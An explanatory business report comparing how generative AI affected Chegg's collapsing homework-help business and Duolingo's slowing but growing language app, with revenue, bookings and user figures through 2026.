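# Chegg, Duolingo and generative AI: what happened to the two companies and what explains it

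## How Chegg and Duolingo make money, and how AI could affect them

Chegg and Duolingo are American online education companies. Chegg, founded in 2005, earns most of its revenue from students, many of them at US colleges, who pay a monthly fee for homework help. Duolingo, founded by a Carnegie Mellon computer science professor and his doctoral student, runs a language-learning app that anyone can use for free, though a minority of users pay. Commentators cite both companies as examples of education businesses destroyed by generative AI, which is software that produces text, speech or images on request. In this report, the term mainly refers to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

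Chegg's revenue has collapsed, while Duolingo's has never fallen. Duolingo's daily users were still growing by 29% a year in autumn 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026), but its revenue growth has slowed sharply and its share price has dropped.

### A student on Chegg

A student with an engineering problem set due that night might type one of the problems into Google and click a link to a Chegg page with the same problem. The page shows the question but keeps the worked solution behind a paywall. To read the solution, the student subscribes by card or PayPal, then pays every month until they cancel.

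Chegg's main product is Chegg Study Pack, a bundle that combines step-by-step homework help with writing tools and a mathematics solver. Students use it to get a correct answer, with the steps, immediately. They have little reason to keep paying when the course ends, and none after they graduate. Chegg says in its *Form 10-K* for 2025 (the annual report that US-listed companies file with the market regulator) that its students have "an inherently high rate of turnover". It therefore has to replace a large part of its customers every year.

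Much of Chegg's audience has found it through search engines. Chegg owns more than a hundred million pieces of learning content, and its managers credit the size and quality of this catalogue with bringing in visitors the company does not pay to attract. Search is a very good way to reach customers because they arrive when they need help with a specific problem. But it also makes Chegg dependent on Google. If Google ranks Chegg's pages lower, or gives searchers less reason to click, fewer students reach the paywall.

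Chegg earned 82% of its 2025 revenue from Academic Services, which covers homework help, writing and mathematics tools, and the advertising around them. The rest came from Chegg Skilling, which consists of job-training courses and Busuu, a language app that Chegg lists as a competitor of Duolingo. In late 2025, Chegg told investors that it planned to seek growth from Skilling and run the academic business to generate cash (Chegg, 2025).

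### A learner on Duolingo

Someone who wants to learn some Spanish before a trip can download Duolingo for free and finish a lesson in a few minutes, after which the app shows an advertisement. The next day, the app sends a reminder. It also displays a "streak", the number of days in a row the learner has completed a lesson. People become attached to their streaks. Duolingo reports in its *Form 10-K* for 2025 that about 15 million of its somewhat more than 50 million daily users had streaks of a year or longer.

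Some learners eventually pay for a subscription. The standard one, Super Duolingo, removes advertisements and adds some features. Duolingo Max, a more expensive tier introduced in 2023, also includes AI features, which by 2025 included Video Call, a spoken conversation with a cartoon character. In early 2026 management decided to move Video Call into the cheaper tier. Learners are most likely to subscribe soon after they join or return, though some do so after years of free use. About 9% of monthly users were paying at the end of 2025, but subscriptions brought in 84% of that year's revenue. Advertising brought in about 8%, and most of the rest came from an English test and small in-app purchases.

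Duolingo's courses are free, so subscribers pay for a more pleasant routine and extra practice. Learning a language takes a long time, so the routine has to last. Duolingo's managers believe that "the hardest part of learning something new is staying motivated", and they design the app on that belief. They have an obvious interest in this being true, but if it is, a chatbot that explains the Spanish subjunctive perfectly competes with only part of what Duolingo offers.

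Duolingo also finds its customers differently. Most hear of it from other people or see the brand on social media, and marketing supplements this. The company notes that people search Google for "Duolingo" much more often than for "learn Spanish". Its learners have usually heard of the app already, whereas Chegg's students come across Chegg when they search for a problem. Duolingo does depend on app stores. In 2025 it took 62% of its revenue through Apple's store and 20% through Google's, and the stores generally keep 15% to 30% of each payment. AI-written answers on search pages do not affect the stores' power over distribution and price.

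Duolingo's free users bring in advertising revenue and also recommend the app to their friends. Duolingo can earn more from each user by showing more advertisements and more prompts to subscribe, but annoyed users recommend the app less or leave. In the shareholder letter attached to Duolingo's *Form 8-K/A* (2026), chief executive Luis von Ahn wrote that such friction was part of the reason user growth had slowed. A slowdown at Duolingo can therefore have causes unrelated to AI.

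### Users, subscribers and money

*Daily active users* (DAU) is the number of people who use an app each day, averaged over a quarter. *Subscribers* are paying customers. Duolingo counts paying accounts at the end of the period, leaving out people on free trials and the non-paying members of family plans. The company produces these counts with its own software, and no outside party has validated them.

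*Conversion* is the share of visitors or free users who become paying subscribers, and *retention* is the share of users or subscribers who stay from one period to the next. Duolingo's user retention reached a record 84% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* (2026). The meaning of a retention rate depends heavily on the length of the period. A firm that keeps 84% of its customers from one year to the next keeps most of them, but a firm that keeps 84% from one month to the next has only about 12 in every 100 left after a year. So retention rates are good for comparing a company with its own past but poor for comparing it with another company.

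For Chegg the arithmetic of new business is short:

new subscribers = visitors × conversion

Suppose a million people visit in a month and 2% subscribe, making 20,000 new subscribers. That number falls to 10,000 if half the visitors disappear, or if they all still come but half as many think the product is worth paying for. Revenue falls equally in both cases, so finding the cause requires looking separately at the number of visits and the share of visitors who subscribe.

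Customers often pay before they receive the service, so sales are measured in two ways. *Bookings* are what customers commit to pay in a period. *Revenue* is the part of that money the company has earned by delivering the service. Suppose a learner buys a one-year Duolingo plan for $84 on 1 October 2025 (an invented price, to keep the sums easy).

| Quarter | Bookings | Revenue | Paid but not yet earned |
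|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $84 | $21 | $63 |
| January–March 2026 | $0 | $21 | $42 |
| April–June 2026 | $0 | $21 | $21 |
| July–September 2026 | $0 | $21 | $0 |

If the learner had decided against buying, Duolingo would have lost $84 of bookings at once, but only $21 of revenue in that quarter and $21 in each of the next three. Most of Duolingo's subscriptions run for twelve months, so a slowdown in sales affects bookings well before it affects revenue. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, Duolingo reported that bookings had grown 24% from a year earlier and revenue 35%. By the end of that quarter, customers had paid it $496 million that it had not yet counted as revenue. Chegg has hardly any prepaid revenue like this because its students mostly subscribe by the month, so a cancellation reduces its revenue within weeks.

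*Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. To continue the example, suppose the app store takes $17 of the $84, and computing, AI and customer support cost Duolingo another $6. That leaves $61, a gross margin of about 73%, close to the 72% Duolingo reported for 2025. Gross margin can fall when a company shrinks, because payment fees fall as customers leave but much of the cost of content and software stays. In 2025 Chegg's revenue fell by 39% but its direct costs fell by only 16%, so its gross margin dropped from 71% to 60%. Chegg's declining gross margin is therefore partly a result of losing customers, and is not a reliable measure of the cost of running AI.

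*Adjusted EBITDA* is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and items the company chooses to exclude. Both companies use it to guide their decisions, and Chegg (2026) forecast $1 million to $2 million of it for the third quarter of 2026. The measure can remove one-time gains that inflate net income. Duolingo's net income for 2025 was $414 million, but $257 million of that came from a one-time tax benefit, which its adjusted EBITDA of $306 million leaves out. The exclusions still deserve some suspicion, because they can also leave out costs that shareholders bear. Duolingo excludes the cost of paying its staff in shares, which was $149 million, equal to nearly half of its adjusted EBITDA.

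### Four ways AI can act on such a firm

**AI can replace the product.** Economists call it *substitution* when customers use an AI tool in place of what the company sells, which reduces demand. For example, a student can photograph a problem and give it to ChatGPT instead of using Chegg. Chegg states that students see ChatGPT and similar products as strong alternatives to specialised services. Chegg seems easier to replace than Duolingo, because it sells answers and many chatbots provide them for free. Duolingo is harder to undercut, because its courses are already free and, by its own estimate, it was competing with thousands of free language apps anyway. But people who subscribe to Duolingo for conversation practice could practise with a chatbot instead. Substitution could also be less direct. Duolingo warns investors that fewer people may want to learn a language at all if translation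 devices become good enough.

**AI can divert customers before they reach the product.** A student who might have paid Chegg searches Google and finds an answer before reaching Chegg's page. Chegg blames AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its ordinary search results, for keeping students off its site. If this were the only effect, visits would fall but the share of remaining visitors who pay would hold up. A business that relies on habit and word of mouth is less exposed, though Duolingo names the operators of app stores and phone operating systems among its potential competitors.

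**AI can improve the product.** Duolingo's Video Call lets learners practice conversation at any hour, which a fixed set of exercises could not. In April 2023, Chegg announced a partnership to use GPT-4, a model from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, and that September it began to roll out a new AI-based service. Chegg says the service has attracted fewer new students than it expected. A better product should raise conversion and retention, but only if it is better than what customers can get elsewhere, and when a firm buys its AI from a supplier, competitors can buy it too. AI features also cost money each time someone uses them. Duolingo expected its gross margin to fall to roughly 69% for most of 2026, mainly because it was opening AI features to more users.

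**AI can lower the cost of making the product.** A *cost saving* means that the company makes the same thing with less money or labour. Writing a language course used to take a lot of staff time, and Duolingo reports that AI lets it produce course material much faster. At Chegg, software can draft explanations that once needed a human expert. But a company that loses customers also spends less, so lower spending alone doesn't show that AI saved money. Chegg announced about 640 job cuts in 2025, saying that competition and students' adoption of generative AI were hurting its business. Those cuts followed from lost demand, so they don't count as labour that AI saved.

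Several of these effects can operate at once, sometimes in a single feature or customer. Video Call improves Duolingo's product but also raises the company's costs. Chegg earns revenue by licensing some of its content to other firms, but acknowledges that they may use it to train AI models that compete with Chegg. Replacement and interception are the hardest effects to separate. If Google had shown only links, a student who reads its AI answer and closes the tab might have clicked through to Chegg and subscribed, or might have opened ChatGPT instead. Chegg also loses a visit when a student goes straight to ChatGPT without searching, so a fall in visits cannot by itself show whether replacement or interception caused the damage.

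## Chegg's record from 2019 to 2026

Chegg's revenue nearly doubled between 2019 and 2021, fell 1% in 2022, and has fallen faster in every full year since. By 2025 it was below its 2019 level. The table gives revenue in millions of dollars. Chegg (2026) splits revenue between its two current reporting lines only for 2023 onwards.

| Year | Total revenue | Change | Academic Services | Chegg Skilling | Subscribers during the year |
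|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 410.9 | +28% | – | – | 3.9 million |
| 2020 | 644.3 | +57% | – | – | 6.6 million |
| 2021 | 776.3 | +20% | – | – | 7.8 million |
| 2022 | 766.9 | −1% | – | – | 8.2 million |
| 2023 | 716.3 | −7% | 639.5 | 76.8 | 7.7 million |
| 2024 | 617.6 | −14% | 543.6 | 74.0 | 6.6 million |
| 2025 | 376.9 | −39% | 308.3 | 68.7 | – |

Almost all of Chegg's recent decline in revenue came from Academic Services, where revenue fell by 15% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The 2025 drop was $235 million, out of a total decline of $241 million. Subscription revenue fell by $224 million, according to Chegg's annual report for 2025. Advertising brought in $18 million less, and the end of the textbook business reduced revenue by another $4 million. An extra $11 million from licensing content to other firms offset a little of this. Skilling revenue fell by 4% in 2024 and 7% in 2025.

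Chegg had a net loss of $837 million in 2024, more than its revenue for the year. Most of the loss came when Chegg wrote down the value of past acquisitions and other assets by $677 million, which did not involve any cash leaving the company. In 2025 it lost $103 million, about half of it from restructuring costs.

### What the lines and the subscriber counts cover

Chegg has regrouped its revenue twice since 2019, which complicates comparisons across years. In 2019 it reported "Chegg Services", mostly online subscriptions, and "Required Materials", mostly textbooks. It later switched to "Subscription Services" and "Skills and Other". It introduced the current categories, "Academic Services" and "Chegg Skilling", in its results for the fourth quarter of 2025.

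The latest change to Chegg's revenue lines moved Busuu, which Chegg bought in 2022, from the subscription line to the one with the job-training courses. Advertising moved in the opposite direction and is now reported with homework help. "Subscription Services" revenue quoted in older articles therefore covers a different set of products from Academic Services, even where the two totals are close. Chegg says the new lines better reflect "the nature of revenue and cash flows". They also separate the collapsing business from the one management wants to grow, which suits a company trying to interest investors in the second.

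Chegg's yearly subscriber count covers everyone who paid at some point in the year, so it is much larger than the number paying at any one time. Chegg counted 6.6 million subscribers for all of 2024, but 3.6 million for the last quarter. By the second quarter of 2025, the quarterly count was down to 2.6 million.

The public series of subscriber figures ends there. The headline figures that Chegg (2026) released for the fourth quarter and full year of 2025 include no subscriber total. Chief executive Dan Rosensweig said only that Chegg Study "continues to serve more than a million students". This measure is looser than the old one and excludes Busuu, so comparing it with the 2024 figure of 6.6 million would exaggerate the fall. Rosensweig also told investors that retention was high, and in the second quarter of 2026 the finance chief, David Longo, called monthly retention "very strong", but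 neither gave a figure.

### From the peak to the ChatGPT warning

Chegg's growth in 2020 and 2021 came while the pandemic kept many students at home, and it ended before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 Chegg warned investors of a slowdown, which it attributed mainly to weak college enrolment. Revenue fell slightly in 2022 even though it now included Busuu's, while the number of subscribers rose by 5%.

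ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. On 1 May 2023, while presenting first-quarter results, Rosensweig told investors that student interest in ChatGPT had jumped since March and that Chegg now believed this was slowing its growth in new customers. He said the company had seen no noticeable effect before March. The share price roughly halved the next day. The warning concerned only students who had not yet signed up, and Chegg said at the time that existing subscribers were staying. Revenue fell by 7% in 2023, a much smaller decline than those that followed.

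### Five rounds of layoffs

Chegg announced its first cut of the period in June 2023, when it let go of about 80 people, or 4% of staff. Four larger rounds followed:

- June 2024: 441 jobs, 23% of staff
- November 2024: 319 jobs, 21%
- May 2025: 248 jobs, 22%
- October 2025: 388 jobs, 45%

Based on the number and percentage of jobs cut in each round of layoffs, Chegg had about 1,900 employees before the June 2024 round, 1,500 before November 2024, 1,100 before May 2025 and 860 before October 2025. At the end of 2025 it had 595 employees, 411 of them outside the United States. The total is higher than expected after the October cut, probably because some of the laid-off employees had not yet left. Chegg expected to pay another $18 million in severance during 2026, most of it in the first quarter. It also closed its American offices and no longer has a headquarters in the country.

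Chegg changed chief executives twice over the same period. Rosensweig, who had run the company since February 2010, handed over to Nathan Schultz, the chief operating officer, in June 2024 and stayed on as executive chairman. The June 2024 layoffs came in Schultz's first month. In October 2025 Rosensweig returned as chief executive, and Schultz moved to an advisory role.

### A sale that did not happen

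On 24 February 2025 Chegg announced that it was reviewing its "strategic alternatives", which were being acquired, going private or carrying on alone. It sued Google over AI Overviews the same day.

The review lasted eight months. On 27 October 2025 the board announced that it had voted unanimously to end it and that Chegg would remain an independent public company. At the same time it announced Rosensweig's return, the October layoffs, and a plan to turn Chegg into a seller of job training to businesses. The layoffs cut a larger share of staff than any of the other four rounds. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the board turned down offers it thought too low or had none worth considering.

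### 2026, quarter by quarter

Revenue has kept falling since the review ended. The table below is also in millions of dollars, and its figures for the first and last quarters of 2026 are Chegg's own forecasts.

| Quarter | Total revenue | Change on a year earlier | Academic Services | Chegg Skilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 77.7 | −43% | 60.2 | 17.6 |
| Q4 2025 | 72.7 | −49% | 55.0 | 17.7 |
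| Q1 2026 (forecast) | 60–62 | – | – | 17.5–18.0 |
| Q2 2026 | 51.8 | −51% | 34.3 | 17.5 |
| Q3 2026 | 46.5 | −40% | 30.0 | 16.4 |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 38–40 | about −46% | – | – |

EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) reports that revenue fell 40% in the third quarter. That was smaller than the second quarter's 51% fall mostly because the comparison was with a weaker quarter. Revenue had dropped from about $105 million in the second quarter of 2025 to under $78 million in the third. Academic Services revenue still halved in the third quarter of 2026. Chegg also forecast a further drop for October to December, even though that period falls almost entirely in term time, when students have homework due.

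Chegg's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.5 million, above its forecast of $43 million to $44 million. Its net loss shrank to $4.7 million, from $17.5 million a year earlier. But adjusted EBITDA has fallen along with revenue, from $12.9 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $9.1 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $5.4 million in the third. For the fourth quarter, Chegg expects adjusted EBITDA of about $1 million and a gross margin of 46% to 48%, compared with 71% in 2024.

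The two reported quarters and the two forecasts add up to roughly $200 million in revenue for 2026, which would be about half of the 2025 figure and a quarter of the 2021 peak.

### From job training to Internships.com

Management's response to the decline changed within a year. In February 2026 Rosensweig said Chegg was rebuilding around job training, or "skilling", a market the company values at $40 billion. He expected Skilling to grow by 10% or more a year. Skilling revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 11% higher than a year earlier, which gave the plan some early support.

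Skilling's revenue growth then slowed to 2% in the second quarter of 2026, and revenue fell 6% in the third. If first-quarter revenue matched Chegg's forecast, Skilling brought in about $52 million in the first nine months. It will almost certainly miss its target of 10% growth for 2026, because it would need around $24 million in the fourth quarter and no quarter since the middle of 2025 has reached $18 million.

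Chegg stopped giving a separate forecast for Skilling when it published its second-quarter results. It said total revenue was the better measure because its two businesses were becoming "increasingly integrated". That may be true, but the change also left investors with less information about the growth business just as it stopped growing.

Chegg is still working to sell these courses, mostly through partners, and it signed six new partners in the first half of 2026. One is OpenSesame, which supplies training courses to employers. *OpenSesame adds Chegg Skills courses to Plus service* (Sugue, 2026) reported in November that OpenSesame had added more than 100 Chegg courses to its subscription service and planned to add another 100 before the end of the year. The subjects include AI, cybersecurity and healthcare administration. Those additions came too late to affect the third-quarter figures.

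Chegg's newer idea is "employability". In September 2026 it introduced a service on Internships.com, which it owns, to help students find internships and first jobs. Under the plan Rosensweig presented with the second-quarter results, the software will match students with openings, tailor their résumés, draft cover letters, fill in and submit applications, and contact alumni for them. Chegg plans to add interview practice and short courses later, and to continue the rollout through 2027. The service would give students a reason to keep using Chegg near graduation, when they now leave.

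There is little evidence yet to judge it by. Chegg counted more than 100,000 visitors by 3 November, and three institutions, the College of Charleston, Salem College and Radford University, were running pilots. But visitor counts don't show how many people will become customers, and Chegg's old business also had many visitors before its traffic collapsed. In the November results, Rosensweig described the company as moving "from a homework help company into an employability company" (quoted in StockStory, *Chegg’s (NYSE:CHGG) Q3 2026*, 2026). Nine months earlier, the stated goal had been to become a skilling company.

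### Debt and the stock exchange

Chegg has managed its debts better than its revenue. In August 2020, when its business was booming, it borrowed $1 billion through convertible notes due in 2026, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares if the share price rises far enough. Chegg bought most of them back early, some at a discount, and by the end of 2025 it owed $53.9 million on them. In February 2026 it paid $19.4 million to retire another $20 million, and at the end of March its balance sheet showed $33.8 million in notes (Chegg, 2026). By 30 September no convertible notes were left.

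Chegg used much of its remaining cash to pay off the last of its notes. Its cash and investments fell from $72.3 million at the end of June to $43.6 million at the end of September, but cash and investments minus debt rose by about $5 million. The company is left without a large reserve if Academic Services stops producing cash before something else starts to.

Chegg's listing on the New York Stock Exchange is less secure. The exchange requires a share's closing price to average at least $1 over 30 trading days, and it has notified Chegg three times that its shares had fallen below this minimum. Chegg (2025) announced the first notice, dated 1 April 2025. The shares recovered, but a second notice came on 12 December. This one carried an extra risk, because the holders of the notes could have demanded immediate repayment if the exchange had delisted the shares.

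In the spring of 2026 shareholders authorised a reverse split, in which a company merges several shares into one so that each has a higher price. The price rose enough without a split for the exchange to confirm on 1 June that Chegg complied again, and Chegg said the board had decided against the split for the time being. On 24 July the exchange sent a third notice (Chegg, 2026). Chegg has six months from that date to comply, according to the filing summary by edgar.tools (2026), which gives it until late January 2027. On 3 November the shares stood at $0.68. A reverse split would raise the share price without changing the value of the company, which was then about $74 million.

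### How Chegg's explanation has changed

Chegg blamed its troubles on enrolment in late 2021. In May 2023 it blamed ChatGPT, but cited only its effect on new customers. By November 2024, when it announced its third round of layoffs, it was also blaming Google's AI Overviews.

In its annual report for 2025, Chegg attributes its difficulties first to recent technological shifts, "notably Google's AI Overviews search experience", and then to students' growing use of free and paid generative AI. It dates Google's broad rollout of AI Overviews to August 2024. But the emphasis varies within the report. Chegg explains the 2025 layoffs by "increased competition and student adoption of generative AI products", without mentioning Google. It attributes the fall in subscription revenue to "reduced traffic which led to fewer subscribers", which could fit either explanation.

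The emphasis in Chegg's explanations shifted again in 2026. In February, Rosensweig's prepared remarks attributed the loss of traffic to "changes in search interfaces" and did not mention students going to chatbots. In the summer, Chegg said more broadly that AI had "created real headwinds for this company". In November, it again said that the use of free and paid generative AI was putting pressure on both traffic and subscriptions, and Rosensweig said that AI had "hit our business hard".

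Some of the change in Chegg's explanations is to be expected, because its situation was changing. AI Overviews did not exist when Chegg first warned about ChatGPT in 2023, so it could not have blamed them then. But Chegg also has an interest in blaming Google. It has been seeking damages from Google since February 2025, and its claim is stronger if Google caused the losses than if students simply found something they liked better. Its filings are good evidence of what it lost and when, but weaker evidence of why.

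## Duolingo's record from 2021 to 2026

Duolingo's revenue has grown every year since ChatGPT appeared. It rose from $251 million in 2021, the year Duolingo listed its shares, to $1,038 million in 2025, and Duolingo now expects about $1.22 billion for 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. But its growth rate and share price have fallen. The shares stood at about $174 the morning after the November 2026 results, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo (DUOL) Surges 7.8% After Q3 2026 Earnings Hit EDGAR* (2026). That is roughly a third of their 2025 peak.

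The slowdown also came late. Duolingo's revenue grew by 47% in 2022, 44% in 2023, 41% in 2024 and 39% in 2025, when Chegg's revenue fell by 39%. Duolingo expects growth to drop sharply in 2026, to 18%.

### The quarterly figures

The table shows users and subscribers in millions, and revenue and bookings in millions of dollars. Each percentage is the change from the same quarter a year earlier. All the figures are Duolingo's own, and those for the third quarter of 2026 appear in Quartr's *Duolingo Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

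| Quarter | Daily users | Change | Paid subscribers | Revenue | Change | Bookings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 20.3 | +62% | 4.8 | 115.7 | +42% | 140.2 | +37% |
| Q2 2023 | 21.4 | +62% | 5.2 | 126.8 | +44% | 137.5 | +41% |
| Q3 2023 | 24.2 | +63% | 5.8 | 137.6 | +43% | 153.6 | +49% |
| Q4 2023 | 26.9 | +65% | 6.6 | 151.0 | +45% | 191.0 | +51% |
| Q1 2024 | 31.4 | +54% | 7.4 | 167.6 | +45% | 197.5 | +41% |
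| Q2 2024 | 34.1 | +59% | 8.0 | 178.3 | +41% | 190.1 | +38% |
| Q3 2024 | 37.2 | +54% | 8.6 | 192.6 | +40% | 211.5 | +38% |
| Q4 2024 | 40.5 | +51% | 9.5 | 209.6 | +39% | 271.6 | +42% |
| Q1 2025 | 46.6 | +49% | 10.3 | 230.7 | +38% | 271.6 | +38% |
| Q2 2025 | 47.7 | +40% | 10.9 | 252.3 | +41% | 268.0 | +41% |
| Q3 2025 | 50.5 | +36% | 11.5 | 271.7 | +41% | 281.9 | +33% |
| Q4 2025 | 52.7 | +30% | 12.2 | 282.9 | +35% | 336.8 | +24% |
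| Q1 2026 | 56.5 | +21% | 12.5 | 292.0 | +27% | 308.5 | +14% |
| Q2 2026 | 58.7 | +23% | 12.7 | 298.5 | +18% | 289.1 | +8% |
| Q3 2026 | 64.9 | +29% | 13.1 | 309.0 | +14% | 316.1 | +12% |

Duolingo's daily users grew by more than 50% year over year in every quarter of 2023 and 2024, the first two full years after ChatGPT's release. Growth then slowed for five consecutive quarters, falling to 21% at the start of 2026, before picking up again.

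User growth fell from 51% in the last quarter of 2024 to 36% in the third quarter of 2025, while revenue growth rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. Revenue growth then fell steeply and was still falling in the third quarter of 2026, by which time user growth had been recovering for two quarters.

Duolingo's bookings are highest in the fourth quarter of each year, so a quarter is best compared with the same quarter a year earlier. Bookings in the second quarter of 2026 were $48 million lower than in the fourth quarter of 2025, but $21 million higher than in the second quarter of 2025.

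Much of the recent growth in daily users comes from people using the app more often. In the second quarter of 2026, the number of people who used it at least once a month rose by 10%, to 140.6 million, according to Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q2 2026* (2026). On an average day, 42% of those monthly users opened the app, up from 37% a year earlier. This suggests that existing users have become more attached to Duolingo, but the total audience is growing much more slowly than the number of daily users.

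There are also reasons to treat these self-reported user counts with a little care. In the third quarter of 2026, Duolingo set aside $11.4 million for a company-wide bonus that depends on fourth-quarter user growth. 24/7 Wall St. reports that shareholders have filed several class actions alleging that the company misled them about user growth. None of this shows that the counts are wrong, and revenue, which auditors do check each year, followed a broadly similar pattern up to 2025.

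### How user growth recovered in 2026

Duolingo began 2026 expecting daily users to grow by about 20% over the year. They grew by 21% in the first quarter, compared with an unusually strong first quarter in 2025. In February 2025 the company had pretended that its owl mascot was dead, and the *Shareholder letter Q1 2026* (2026) acknowledges that this "Dead Duo" campaign lifted user numbers at the time. Growth then rose to 23% and 29%, and management expects a similar rate in the fourth quarter.

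Von Ahn attributes most of the recovery to improvements in the app (Sanders, 2026, *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). Duolingo runs hundreds of experiments a week, showing different versions of a feature to different users and keeping the one that works best. Most of the gains have come from retaining users.

The record retention rate of 84% that Duolingo reported for the second quarter is a daily rate. It covers people who use the app on a given day and also used it at some point in the previous seven days, and 84% of them come back the next day. The rate was only about 1% higher than a year earlier, but small changes in it add up. If every user had an 83% chance of returning each day, an unbroken run of days would last 5.9 days on average. At 84% it would last 6.25 days, or 6% longer. (Real users differ a lot from one another, so this only shows the size of the effect.)

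One-off events also helped growth. In June 2026 Duolingo let learners restore their longest-ever streak by completing three lessons, and 15.4 million did so. Nearly 8 million of them had no active streak when the event began. If each of those 8 million used the app on ten extra days that month, the event would have added about 0.9 million to the quarter's average daily users. That is nearly two percentage points of growth, about as much as growth rose between the first and second quarters. The ten days are a guess, but the event was large enough to affect growth.

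In the third quarter, joint promotions with two mobile games, Brawl Stars and Eggy Party, brought in more users. Players had to return to Duolingo on several days to earn their rewards, and von Ahn said retention among these users was good. Chess, which Duolingo added as a subject in 2025, reached 10 million daily users by November 2026, up from about 7 million in February. Some of those people also study a language, so the total is a poor guide to how many came to Duolingo for chess alone. Because of chess, growth in daily users no longer reflects only demand for language lessons.

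### Why bookings growth sank to 8%

Bookings growth fell from 24% at the end of 2025 to 14% and then 8%, the lowest so far. Duolingo had planned part of this slowdown. In its *Shareholder letter Q4 / FY 2025* (2026), von Ahn forecast bookings growth of around 11% for 2026, because the company would put less pressure on free users to pay.

Year-over-year growth was also harder to achieve in the second quarter because three things had lifted bookings in the same quarter of 2025. Duolingo had raised a price, earned more than usual from advertising, and begun to introduce Energy, a system that limits how much free users can do in one sitting.

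Exchange rates make the drop in bookings growth between the first two quarters of 2026 look worse than it was. More than half of Duolingo's bookings come from outside the United States, and a weaker dollar makes them worth more in the company's accounts. At the previous year's exchange rates, bookings would have grown 20% in the last quarter of 2025, 9% in the first quarter of 2026 and 6% in the second, so most of the underlying slowdown had happened by March.

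Subscriptions have done better than the rest of the business. In the third quarter of 2026, subscription bookings grew by 16%, while other bookings (advertising, the English test and in-app purchases) fell by about 10%, from roughly $42 million to $38 million. Lower advertising may explain some of that drop, since Duolingo decided to make the free app less annoying, but the English test could also be responsible.

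In the second quarter, paid subscribers grew by 17% and subscription bookings by only 10%. Subscription Insider's *Duolingo’s Q2 Paid Subscriber Growth Outpaces Subscription Bookings* (2026) points out that the two figures measure different things. Somebody who bought a year's subscription the previous October still counts as a subscriber at the end of June, but their payment is not in the second quarter's bookings. The subscriber count therefore reacts slowly when sales weaken or improve.

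### Why revenue can keep slowing after users recover

Revenue trails bookings because Duolingo earns the price of a one-year plan gradually. To estimate the size of the lag, suppose that every subscription lasted twelve months and that sales came in evenly over each quarter. The average subscription would then start halfway through a quarter. An eighth of its price would become revenue in that quarter, a quarter of it in each of the next three, and the last eighth in the one after that. Adding up the subscriptions that are running at any time gives:

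subscription revenue ≈ ⅛ × this quarter's subscription bookings + ¼ × the total for the previous three quarters + ⅛ × those of the same quarter a year earlier

Subscription bookings were $278.4 million in the third quarter of 2026. They were $250.3 million, $268.1 million and $296.6 million in the previous three quarters, and $240.2 million a year earlier. The formula gives subscription revenue of about $269 million. Adding the $38 million from advertising, tests and purchases, most of which Duolingo records as revenue immediately, gives $306 million. Actual revenue was $309 million, so the simplification is close enough to be useful.

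Revenue growth fell from 18% to 14% in the third quarter, even though bookings growth rose from 8% to 12%. Only an eighth of the quarter's subscription bookings counted towards its revenue, and the rest of its subscription revenue came from sales made over the previous year. Those sales no longer included the ones from spring 2025, when bookings had grown by 41%.

The weak second quarter of 2026 will also hold back revenue growth, because it will count for a full 25% of the calculation until early 2027. Duolingo forecasts bookings growth of 13% and revenue growth of 14% for the last quarter of 2026. If bookings then grew by another 13% in the first quarter of 2027, the same arithmetic would put revenue growth at about 12%. Revenue growth would still be slowing a year after user growth began to recover. Finance chief Gillian Munson similarly told investors in November that subscriber figures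 largely track revenue and could reach their low point in a couple of quarters.

There is also a delay before payment, because new users don't necessarily subscribe at once. A lapsed learner might restore a streak in June, start a free trial in August and buy a one-year plan in September. Duolingo would count this learner as a user in June and a subscriber in September, and would recognize the last of the payment as revenue the following September. Duolingo is testing longer free trials, which it says raise the share of people who subscribe, but they also lengthen this delay.

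These delays can explain why revenue and subscribers trail users, but they don't show that the new users will eventually pay. Duolingo had about 23 subscribers for every 100 daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 20 a year later. Its quarterly bookings per daily user fell by 13%, from $5.58 to $4.87. Both declines would also occur if recent arrivals were less willing to pay than earlier ones. One mildly encouraging sign is that Duolingo added about 400,000 subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 200,000 in the second, though it had added about 600,000 in the third quarter of 2025.

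Munson told Reuters (2026) that the returns on the company's investments would come in "2027 and beyond". That is reasonable given how the accounting works, but it means the 2026 results can't show whether the strategy has succeeded.

### Profit and cash

Duolingo is spending more while growing more slowly. In the third quarter of 2026, its research and development costs rose by 30% and its operating income fell by 31%, to $24.2 million. Adjusted EBITDA fell from $80.0 million to $78.7 million.

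Over a longer period, Duolingo has become much more profitable. Its adjusted EBITDA rose from $192 million in 2024 to $306 million in 2025, and FinancialContent's *Duolingo’s (NASDAQ:DUOL) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 11.1%* (2026) gives a forecast of $323 million for 2026. Duolingo had predicted that its gross margin would fall to roughly 69% in 2026, but lower AI costs helped it reach 72.6% in the second quarter and a record in the third. At the end of June the company had about $1.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, so unlike Chegg it can afford to wait for a plan to work.

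### AI products and events in date order

- March 2023: Duolingo launches Max, with features built on GPT-4.
- September 2024: Duolingo introduces Video Call for Max subscribers.
- 28 April 2025: Von Ahn publishes a memo declaring Duolingo "AI-first", which draws a public backlash.
- 30 April 2025: Duolingo releases 148 courses made with generative AI, more than doubling the number it offers.
- 5 November 2025: Von Ahn tells investors that teaching quality and user growth will come before near-term revenue.
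- 26 February 2026: Duolingo turns those priorities into a plan for 2026, sets a goal of 100 million daily users in 2028, and announces that Video Call will move to Super.
- May 2026: Duolingo reports that Video Call has begun to reach Super subscribers, and that it published 20,500 course units in the first quarter, compared with 7,100 a quarter in 2025 and 1,800 in 2024.
- 3 November 2026: Duolingo announces the end of Max.

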